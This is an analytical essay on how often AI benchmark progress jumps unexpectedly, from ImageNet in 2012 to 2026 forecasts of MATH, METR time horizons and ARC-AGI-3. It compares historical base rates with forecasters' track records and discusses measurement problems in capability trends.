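Error rates on speech and image benchmarks are most like measures of product performance, the kind of trend that jumped least often. Six trends are too few to give a precise rate, but a plausible reason for the difference is that people rarely work steadily on a feature for its own sake. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* describes the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 whose shells rose about 25 miles, against a previous record of around one mile. The shells went that high because the Germans wanted to frighten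 Parisians from 75 miles away. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build one.

Forecasters could have foreseen some of the jumps by following a second trend. Until 1919, ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete for the record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. A forecaster could have seen this jump approaching from the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not from Atlantic crossings alone.

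Neural networks before 2012 were in a similar position. They had been improving on smaller tests, but ImageNet's past winning scores didn't reflect that progress. The comparison with planes and ships is imperfect, because a plane's speed over land is in the same units as a ship's speed at sea, while an error rate on handwritten digits can't be converted into one on photographs.

A jump can also help forecasters predict later progress. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. AI Impacts calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but the ImageNet record fits it. After the 36% fall in 2012, the winning error fell by 29%, 43% and 47% in the next three contests. A forecaster who had not foreseen AlexNet would still have had some reason to expect fast progress after it.

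### Jumps in AI tasks

Only two of the areas that AI Impacts studied were AI tasks, image recognition and computer chess, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Sarah Constantin compared more tasks in her 2017 survey of AI performance and saw clear jumps from deep learning in speech and image recognition, but none in strategy games or language tasks. The best chess programs improved at a roughly constant rate, apart from a jump in 2008 that came with better hardware and did not involve deep learning. AlphaGo, which beat leading players of the board game Go, was far ahead of its predecessors but also used far more hardware and data.

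In language, Constantin found that the best systems on tests of word analogies and paraphrase recognition did not use deep learning, and that the first neural networks for question answering stayed on the existing trend. She found machine translation hard to judge. People rated Google's new neural translations of 2016 much better than the old ones, but the standard automatic score showed no clear improvement.

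She also later added a note correcting her claim that image-recognition progress on ImageNet was slowing, which she had based on the flattening accuracy curve. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink as programs approach it. She wrote that improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale of error, with a jump in 2012.

Constantin's results for language were soon out of date. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found modest improvements on language benchmarks until 2018, then a slight cluster of large ones in 2018 and 2019. It also cites the 2021 edition of the AI Index, a yearly review of the field, which found that progress in vision was flattening while language programs were outpacing the available tests. Neural networks have since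 taken over language tasks as well, though Constantin had speculated that deep learning might be best suited to sights and sounds rather than symbols. For both images in 2011 and language in 2017, several years without a jump were a poor guide to what came next.

Ott and colleagues made the broadest survey of benchmark histories, collecting results on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public repository. Only 654 benchmarks had at least five successive record scores spread over at least a year. Some of these used several scoring measures, so the 654 benchmarks produced 1,079 curves, which a clustering program sorted by shape.

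| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a breakthrough | 241 | 22% |

About 22% of the curves resembled the popular picture of a breakthrough. This is much higher than one in seventy, but the two figures measure different things. The researchers rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before sorting it, so a "breakthrough" here is a late gain that is large relative to the benchmark's own total progress. It may be only a few percentage points. The 22% also covers a benchmark's whole history. If we assume a typical history lasted five years, the chance of a breakthrough in any one year would be about 5%.

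Missing results may inflate the figure. Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of the literature that the repository contained only about a third of all record scores. If three small improvements are missing and the fourth is present, the curve shows one large step.

A forecaster in the middle of a flat stretch can't tell which kind of curve it will become, whereas the researchers sorted the curves after seeing how each had continued. They concluded that progress on benchmarks remains "rather unpredictable and prone to unexpected bursts". Their example of continuous growth is ImageNet, but their image classification records are sparse before 2013, so that curve presumably shows mostly progress made after convolutional networks had taken over.

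### The argument that large jumps are rare

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, uses these base rates to plan for future AI. It assumes that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing, data and research effort increase. If that is right, developers can test each system and prepare for the next one, so they do not need safeguards against arbitrarily powerful systems from the start.

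The paper draws on AI Impacts' historical cases and on essays by Katja Grace, one of the investigation's primary authors, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Both had reviewed reasons for expecting AI progress to jump and found them weak. DeepMind's researchers add that in large research fields, many groups work on different parts of a problem. If all the parts are necessary, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many partly independent gains, which varies less than the individual gains. Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first, which leaves fewer big ones to find.

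AI Impacts' comparison of features and performance supports this argument, since the measures that people most directly cared about jumped least. But speech and image recognition before the breakthroughs are poor tests of it, because only four teams entered the ImageNet challenge in 2011, and telephone speech recognition had lost its main American funding programme six years earlier. The argument applies best to a field with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars, such as AI today.

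The paper's standard for a large jump is also high. A system must go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. The researchers searched for cases in which a language model went from guessing to over 90% correct and found only a few. One was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, on a set of mathematical word problems. Another was its successor, GPT-4, on a test designed to be difficult for such models. In both cases, the computing used for training had increased about tenfold or more.

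AlexNet would not count as a large jump by this standard, because older systems already labelled about three-quarters of the photographs correctly. The paper also describes broad benchmark scores as predictable even when forecasts across a tenfold increase in computing are off by up to 20 percentage points. The 2011 trend lines missed AlexNet's result by only about seven points. So even if large jumps in DeepMind's sense are rare, we should still expect to be surprised by results like AlexNet's.

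The researchers acknowledge that the historical rates may not apply after a large enough change in the basic approach to AI. They also say a radically different training technique could leap ahead of existing systems, though they think this is unlikely. The breakthroughs of 2011 and 2012 were changes of method, so their argument would have done little to help a forecaster anticipate them.

AI Impacts' own summary is less reassuring than DeepMind's use of it. The investigation found that jumps were more common than its author had previously thought, "though still not that common".

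### The argument that any jump can be smoothed away

Critics doubt that such counts mean much. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Christiano that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once people know which measure to plot, even if it did not look gradual at the time. A commenter on Sempere's post went further and argued that anyone who searches enough archives and tries enough variables can make a development look continuous. The number of coronavirus cases also followed a smooth curve, but the commenter thought it more useful to ask whether the effects were sudden for the large groups of people who had to respond.

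AI Impacts' own cases show how much the choice matters:

- The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if one expects exponential growth. If one expects the accelerating curve that warships had been following, it was 11 to 13 years ahead.
- The first Atlantic telegraph was a jump of more than 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message. It was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.
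- Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per unit of weight. They were not clearly an advance in energy per dollar.

The choice of measure can also create jumps, because with enough measures to choose from, somebody will probably find one that jumped. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one participant called GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had followed a known relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts text. Another replied that the researchers' beliefs didn't matter, only how far the model had improved on the previous best and how long it had taken to train. A third pointed out that a model can follow the trend on one measure and still jump on another, such as writing code, but thought that GPT-3 probably wasn't a jump in anything important.

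Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth measures. He argued that if he had smoothed away any jumps, his count of 12 in 50 would be too low. This is a fair answer to the charge that he had explained jumps away, but he admitted that his interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many.

DeepMind's researchers discuss a version of the same problem in language models, where many sudden gains occur on tests that give credit only for a completely correct answer. The gains become gradual when answers are scored with partial credit, but users often need the whole answer to be right. DeepMind's researchers concede that picking the gradual measure after seeing a jump may itself be hindsight bias.

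### Speech and images on different scales

The Switchboard comparison of 2011 shows the effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The deep network reduced the word error rate on the Fisher calls from 27.4% to 18.5%, a fall of a third. Suppose instead that a user needs every word of a ten-word sentence to be right, and that mistakes are independent. The chance of a perfect sentence is then

(1 − 0.274)^10 ≈ 4% for the Gaussian mixtures

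(1 − 0.185)^10 ≈ 13% for the deep network

The share of perfect sentences more than triples. Real mistakes cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but a chart of the error rate would show a solid improvement while a chart of perfect sentences would show a leap. A chart of the best published systems would show almost no change.

The time window matters just as much. A plot of error rates on telephone speech from 2004 to 2016 shows seven flat years and then a rapid drop. From 1995 to 2016, the error rate fell from about 50% to 5.8%, an average relative reduction of about 10% a year, and the longer series could look like continuous improvement with an interruption.

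Ott and colleagues measure the size of a single improvement as its share of all the progress between the first score and the last. The table applies this measure to AlexNet's 2012 image-recognition result, using ImageNet's winning scores.

| Scale | AlexNet's share of progress, 2010–2012 | AlexNet's share of progress, 2010–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 80% | 36% |
| Logarithm of error | 84% | 18% |

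In October 2012, AlexNet accounted for at least four-fifths of all the improvement since the ImageNet contest began. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 18% of the improvement through 2017, compared with 14% if each of the seven contests after the first had contributed equally. The improvements in 2014 and 2015 were both larger on that scale, so AlexNet looks less exceptional now than it did in 2012.

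The critics are therefore right that whether something was a "jump" often depends on choices made afterwards. But a forecaster can make those choices beforehand. For example, a hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2011 could have estimated the chance that the winning ImageNet error would fall by at least a quarter within a year. Smoothing the trend later wouldn't change whether such a fall had happened, and forecasters can count how often falls of that size occur.

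The records of telephone speech recognition contain one earlier jump. On DARPA's fixed test, the best error rate fell from 27.8% in 2002 to 17.4% in 2003. Teams using Gaussian mixtures achieved this 37% relative reduction, which was slightly larger than AlexNet's 36%. If no other year from 2003 to 2011 had a fall that large, the rate is one year in nine, or 11%. Starting the count in 2003 inflates the rate, because that was the year of the jump. Starting in 1996 gives one year in sixteen, or about 6%, if none of the earlier years had such a fall. The yearly record is patchy, and a single event in another field can't support a precise estimate. Even so, a forecaster who knew about the 2003 result at the end of 2011 should not have put the chance of such a fall on ImageNet near zero.

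## How well have forecasts handled jumps since 2021?

Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI test scores and compared them with later results. These forecasts were made before the results were known, so they avoid most of the hindsight that affects accounts of 2012. They also show whether people allow for jumps when they know that jumps sometimes happen.

### The 2021 contest

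In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning group at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks tested language models, MATH with competition mathematics problems and MMLU with multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other two tested how well programs could recognise actions in video and label CIFAR-10 pictures that had been altered to cause errors.

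Between 60 and 70 people took part through the forecasting site Hypermind, for a prize of $5,000 per benchmark. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their central estimates.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

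The MATH and MMLU scores both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected it to rise by about six points, but it rose by 43. They had expected a score of about 52% in June 2025, but a program almost reached that level roughly three years earlier.

Google published the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva, on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The record until then had been about 7%, so if Google had waited until July, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about 6 points too high instead of about 38 points too low.

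When Steinhardt's group published MATH, they noted that accuracy rose very slowly as language models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. Like Roger Moore's extrapolation of speech errors, this was a sensible forecast of where the existing approach would lead, but it didn't say when a better one would arrive. Google had trained Minerva further on 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. In 2021 hardly anyone had tried that or much else on MATH, so forecasters had about as little to go on as someone with two ImageNet scores in 2011. That was a good reason to use a very wide range, and so was the jump on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

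The miss isn't explained by Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter, or by the average payout, which was only about $80 per benchmark. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software without the limit. By June 2022, the score had already reached about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

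### Better forecasts after the jump

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 a few weeks after Minerva appeared. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the actual MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

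Two questions are a small sample, but extrapolations of ImageNet scores had also improved after AlexNet. Steinhardt's reasons held up fairly well too. He had expected larger models to account for most of the gain on MMLU, and OpenAI's larger model, GPT-4, set the record. On MATH, he had overlooked the effect of training models on more data, and he also suspects that much of the gain came from a step that GPT-4's developers had added only to make its solutions easier to read line by line.

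Whether a forecast proved correct depended on the contest's rules as much as on the forecaster's reasoning. In August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's contest did not allow calculators, because a program with a calculator can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. A forecaster who had correctly foreseen such tools would therefore have got the question wrong.

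In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people predicted long-term risks and some nearer events. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on questions mostly about world politics. In the first round, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, failing to allow for Minerva, which had just reached 50% or was about to. They raised their forecasts in the second round, but in August 2023 the Metaculus crowd still put the chance that the 2024 score would exceed their new 95th percentile at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU, when it should have been 5% for both.

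*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's later report, scored forecasts on 38 questions that had closed by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes its survey from November and December 2025, which included a question about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

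This looks similar to the MATH case, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-5.2's score came from the problems for the third quarter of 2025, and the organisers replace the problems regularly, so the next set could be harder. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post also pointed out that the hard section had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five.

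With only 15 problems, a program's score depends partly on luck. A program with an independent 14% chance of solving each problem will solve five or more about one time in twenty. The benchmark records the best of many programs, so the chance that at least one does this well is higher. The result still counts against the experts, because they were forecasting the best score and not a program's underlying ability, but it should lower one's opinion of them less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests. The forecasts also varied a good deal, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

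The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later survey, which asked for forecasts of the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. To measure time horizons, the research nonprofit METR records how long skilled people take over a range of software tasks, then finds the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in the stricter version used here. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon measured was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

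On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the gain that experts had expected over eight months came in under three weeks. The forecast may still prove too high or too low, but it would be right only if progress nearly stopped for the rest of the year.

The experts' longer forecast fits the trend even less well. They expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028 and the public by 2037. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that this horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months, so anyone who gave the experts' date must have expected growth to slow soon.

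### Forecasts that were right or too fast

Forecasting groups tend to publicise their surprises, so these examples may exaggerate how badly people do. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a less selective picture. It scores a survey's forecasts on five benchmarks related to AI research. RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, has its own scale, on which scores can exceed 1.

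| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The typical forecaster expected rapid progress on all five, but was too optimistic about one and too cautious about the other four, though only slightly on two of those. The FrontierMath forecast is the most striking, because the score rose by almost as many points as the MATH score had in 2022, and this time forecasters expected it. They may have been helped by a score of 24% from OpenAI's o3 model, also listed by Epoch AI, which raised the record at about the time of the survey. A forecaster who knew of that result had to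 predict a rise of 16 points instead of 38.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described how AI might develop from 2025 to the end of 2027 and included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario by dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. If a measure should have risen by 20 points in a year and rose by 13, the ratio is 0.65. Their overall figure was about 0.65, which they raised to about 0.75 in July 2026. The overall figure depends on how they combined very different measures, and averaging the individual predictions gives 0.75 even on the earlier data.

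*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October, compares several groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months. Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the heads of AI companies were usually too optimistic. He thinks events the company heads expected in six months typically took six to 18. He calls this error small, but at the upper end these events took three times as long as expected.

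Together with the two surveys, this suggests that forecasters since 2021 have more often been too cautious than too bold. But adding a fixed amount to every estimate would be a mistake. Doing so after MATH would have made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified less accurate, and the predictions in AI 2027 much less accurate.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Another way to reduce surprises is to forecast a combined measure of many benchmarks instead of a single test. Individual benchmarks tend to go from very hard to nearly solved in a few years or even months, which leaves little data for fitting a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one long series. Epoch uses the method, with different units, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

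They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, measured in the same units. The model's expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large and the score rises from near 0% to near 100% over a small gain in capability.

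Suppose a benchmark has D = 2 and α = 2. A model with C = 1 should score 12%, one with C = 2 should score 50% and one with C = 3 should score 88%. If another model has only been tested on an easier benchmark, the program can still place it on the scale, as long as enough models have been tested on both.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models by adjusting every C, D and α until the expected scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The fit alone does not set the scale, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the expected scores unchanged. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

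The formula contains no dates, yet the best models' capability rises almost linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). Capability also closely matches METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, and it accounted for 85% of the variation among the rest. Extending the capability trend to October 2028 gives a value of about 4.4, which they translate into tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

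A single number cannot fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude models did better on software repairs than the formula predicted and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the index in 2026

Such an index leaves out jumps like the one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50% when the test appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

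Over the same period, Epoch's index rose at about its usual pace. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the rate since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year.

The formula allows both to be true. Raising the ARC score from 0.50% to 62.7% requires α × C to rise by 5.8. At its usual rate of 0.55 units a year, C rises by about a quarter of a unit between March and September, so α would have to be more than 20, compared with 1 for WinoGrande. Either the puzzles are all similar in difficulty, or the newest models improved on them far more than on other tests. The ARC scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

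Nor could the index have warned anyone in March. A score of 0.50% means that α × (C − D) is about −5.3, but it leaves α and D unknown:

- With a slope of 1, the best model is 5.3 units short of a 50% score. At the usual pace, that takes almost ten years.
- With a slope of 20, it is 0.26 units short, which takes about six months.

Ho and colleagues saw this problem in their own results. They warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every score on them was near zero.

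The forecast became much easier after July. A straight line through the March and July scores gives about 40% for 3 September. Assuming instead that the score moves along the S-shaped curve at a steady pace gives between 60% and 68%, depending on the start date used in March. The actual score was 62.7%. This backtest is only suggestive, because it uses two data points and a scale chosen after the result was known, but it fits the pattern of ImageNet and MATH.

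A forecaster would also have needed to know which of Astra's scores counted. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzles to the model and carries out its moves. With a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day.

Whether combining tests into an index removes a false jump or hides a real one depends on what caused the jump. If a score shoots up because a benchmark's questions are all equally hard, the test itself created the jump, and an index rightly smooths it. But if a new method greatly improves one kind of task, an average over dozens of tests will barely move, even though the improvement is real. An index of image benchmarks in October 2012 would have hidden AlexNet's gain this way, because the best scores on PASCAL VOC and Caltech-101 had not yet changed.

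The method can also hide a jump that has already happened. When models suddenly do well on a test, the program can fit much of the jump by giving the test a steeper slope or a lower difficulty, with little change to its estimates of the models' capabilities. A smooth index is therefore weak evidence that there was no jump.

### When the slope changes

A forecast based on an index can still be wrong if the general rate of progress changes. Epoch found that its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and a forecaster extending the older trend would have missed that change. The next table shows forecasts of the index for September 2026 made from several earlier points. GPT-6 Astra's actual score was 167.

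| Starting point | Source of the yearly rate | Rate | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (125.8) | Epoch's trend before April 2024 | 7.9 | 153 | 14 too low |
| o1, December 2024 (142.3) | GPT-4 to o1 | 9.5 | 159 | 8 too low |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | o1 to GPT-5 | 11.5 | 162 | 5 too low |
| GPT-5, August 2025 (150) | Epoch's trend after April 2024 | 15 | 166 | 1 too low |

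The first forecast covered three and a half years and was off by almost a year of progress at the newer rate. That is respectable for a forecast made without knowing the rate would change, and far better than the forecasting record on MATH or ARC-AGI-3. The table makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Epoch calculated the early scores years later and revises them as new results come in. The last row is the fairest test because its rate uses only data up to December 2025.

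METR's trend changed more. In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a horizon of about an hour. Continuing the trend for a year would have given a little over three hours, but in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, nearly four times as long.

By then METR had published an update in which the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series. In March 2026 it corrected an error in its method, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months, which is also well below seven months.

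Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes evidence of a further change. After four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that progress there, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report on the grounds that competitors could use it, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. A forecaster should give it less weight than a public series, even though it is the newest evidence.

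### The plateau forecast of February 2026

Others expected the trend to bend the other way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models that METR had tested:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the other two numbers set how fast and when the curve rises. An S-curve looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint, called the inflection point, and then levels off. METR had also tried such a curve and placed the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues placed it on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

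The two groups measured error differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for a ten-second horizon as for a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizon itself. The older models' horizons are so short that missing them by a large factor adds almost nothing to the total error, so the last few models determine the curve's shape. The S-curve had a much lower average error than METR's exponential on this measure, 27 compared with 340, but it had an extra parameter, and METR had not tried to minimise that kind of error.

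The paper gives no number for the ceiling, but the formula implies an upper limit. At the inflection point σ is one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. GPT-5 came out two months later, with a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures. The curve was still rising, so its value in June must have been lower, and the ceiling can be no more than about twice 214 minutes, or seven hours. This limit is approximate because the fit used an earlier version of METR's data.

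The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in the same month that the paper appeared, and METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more that spring.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components. In simplified form,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents what a language model learns in ordinary training. The reasoning term represents the gain from training it to work through a problem step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024. Each term follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. When growth in one term slows, growth in another can take over, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like steady exponential growth until the breakthroughs stop and the total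 levels off.

They prove a version of this for the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows by a steadily smaller percentage between the first and the last, and then flattens. The doubling time of METR's horizons instead became shorter after 2023. This counts more against the simplified theorem than against the fitted two-component model, which can produce a speed-up when its reasoning term begins to matter.

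The fitted model stays close to METR's old exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. By February the actual horizon was already several times what the exponential implied, so both forecasts were too low before they diverged. METR's data can't show what happened after July, because METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. Epoch's index was still on its trend in September, which is evidence against a general plateau.

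Data from AI companies' own work point to slower gains than the benchmarks do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI figures on the company's internal tasks. The length of task that its models could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' use of tasks that a program can mark automatically, when real research is messier. Four months of data from one company can't establish a plateau, but forecasts of benchmark scores and of useful work may need different dates, as they did for speech recognition after 2016.

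Ge and colleagues called their curve a plausible alternative and considered continued exponential growth plausible too. The curve failed, but their broader argument still holds. Forecasting continued exponential growth means expecting new breakthroughs to arrive about as often as before, and no curve fitted to past horizons can show whether they will.

### Objections to the measurements

All these extrapolations assume that scores from different years measure the same thing. In the preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked that assumption against public records for 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and identified three difficulties.

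The first concerns forecasts from computing power. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a published estimate of the computing used to train them and a 50% time horizon from METR. Of the 27 systems that companies released without public weights, 19 had no computing estimate, including every one from 2026. METR had tested none of the 35 systems with public weights. This leaves few cases for relating computing to capability, and secrecy probably makes them unrepresentative.

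Changes to a benchmark can also distort a trend. METR replaced its first set of tasks with a second, and Costa compared seven systems tested on both. One doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, though with so few systems the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems. A trend that joins old scores to new ones without adjustment would show faster progress even if the systems had improved at a constant rate. METR's contrast between 89 and 196 days avoids this problem because both figures come from the new version.

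Costa's third objection is that 52 of the 71 numerical results in his record (73%) come from one source, METR's second set of tasks. If those tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results share the fault, and counting them separately overstates the evidence. The percentage partly reflects his choice of systems and measures, which he assembled to relate computing to METR's horizons. He calls the collection an audit sample and doesn't claim that it represents the whole field. Epoch's index draws on many more benchmarks, so this objection applies mainly to forecasts of task length.

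In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy institute, review forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). They report that the forecast dates have moved much earlier. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Speech researchers' forecast dates moved later between 1997 and 2009, and extending that trend would have made their forecasts worse, so recent revisions are a weak guide to the next ones.

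Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring for discontinuities as well as extrapolating trends. Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue to drive it, and that assumption failed for ImageNet in 2012 and for MATH in 2022. They suggest watching several indicators, including private benchmarks and how much AI researchers rely on AI in their work.

They also note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities can be trusted. This is a particular problem for jumps, which are supposed to be unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of a jump on each of 20 independent benchmarks. The chance of seeing no jumps at all is 36% if the forecaster is right, and 12% if the true chance for each benchmark is 10%. Seeing no jumps on 20 benchmarks would therefore be only weak evidence that 5% was the better figure, and the 2021 contest covered only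 four benchmarks.
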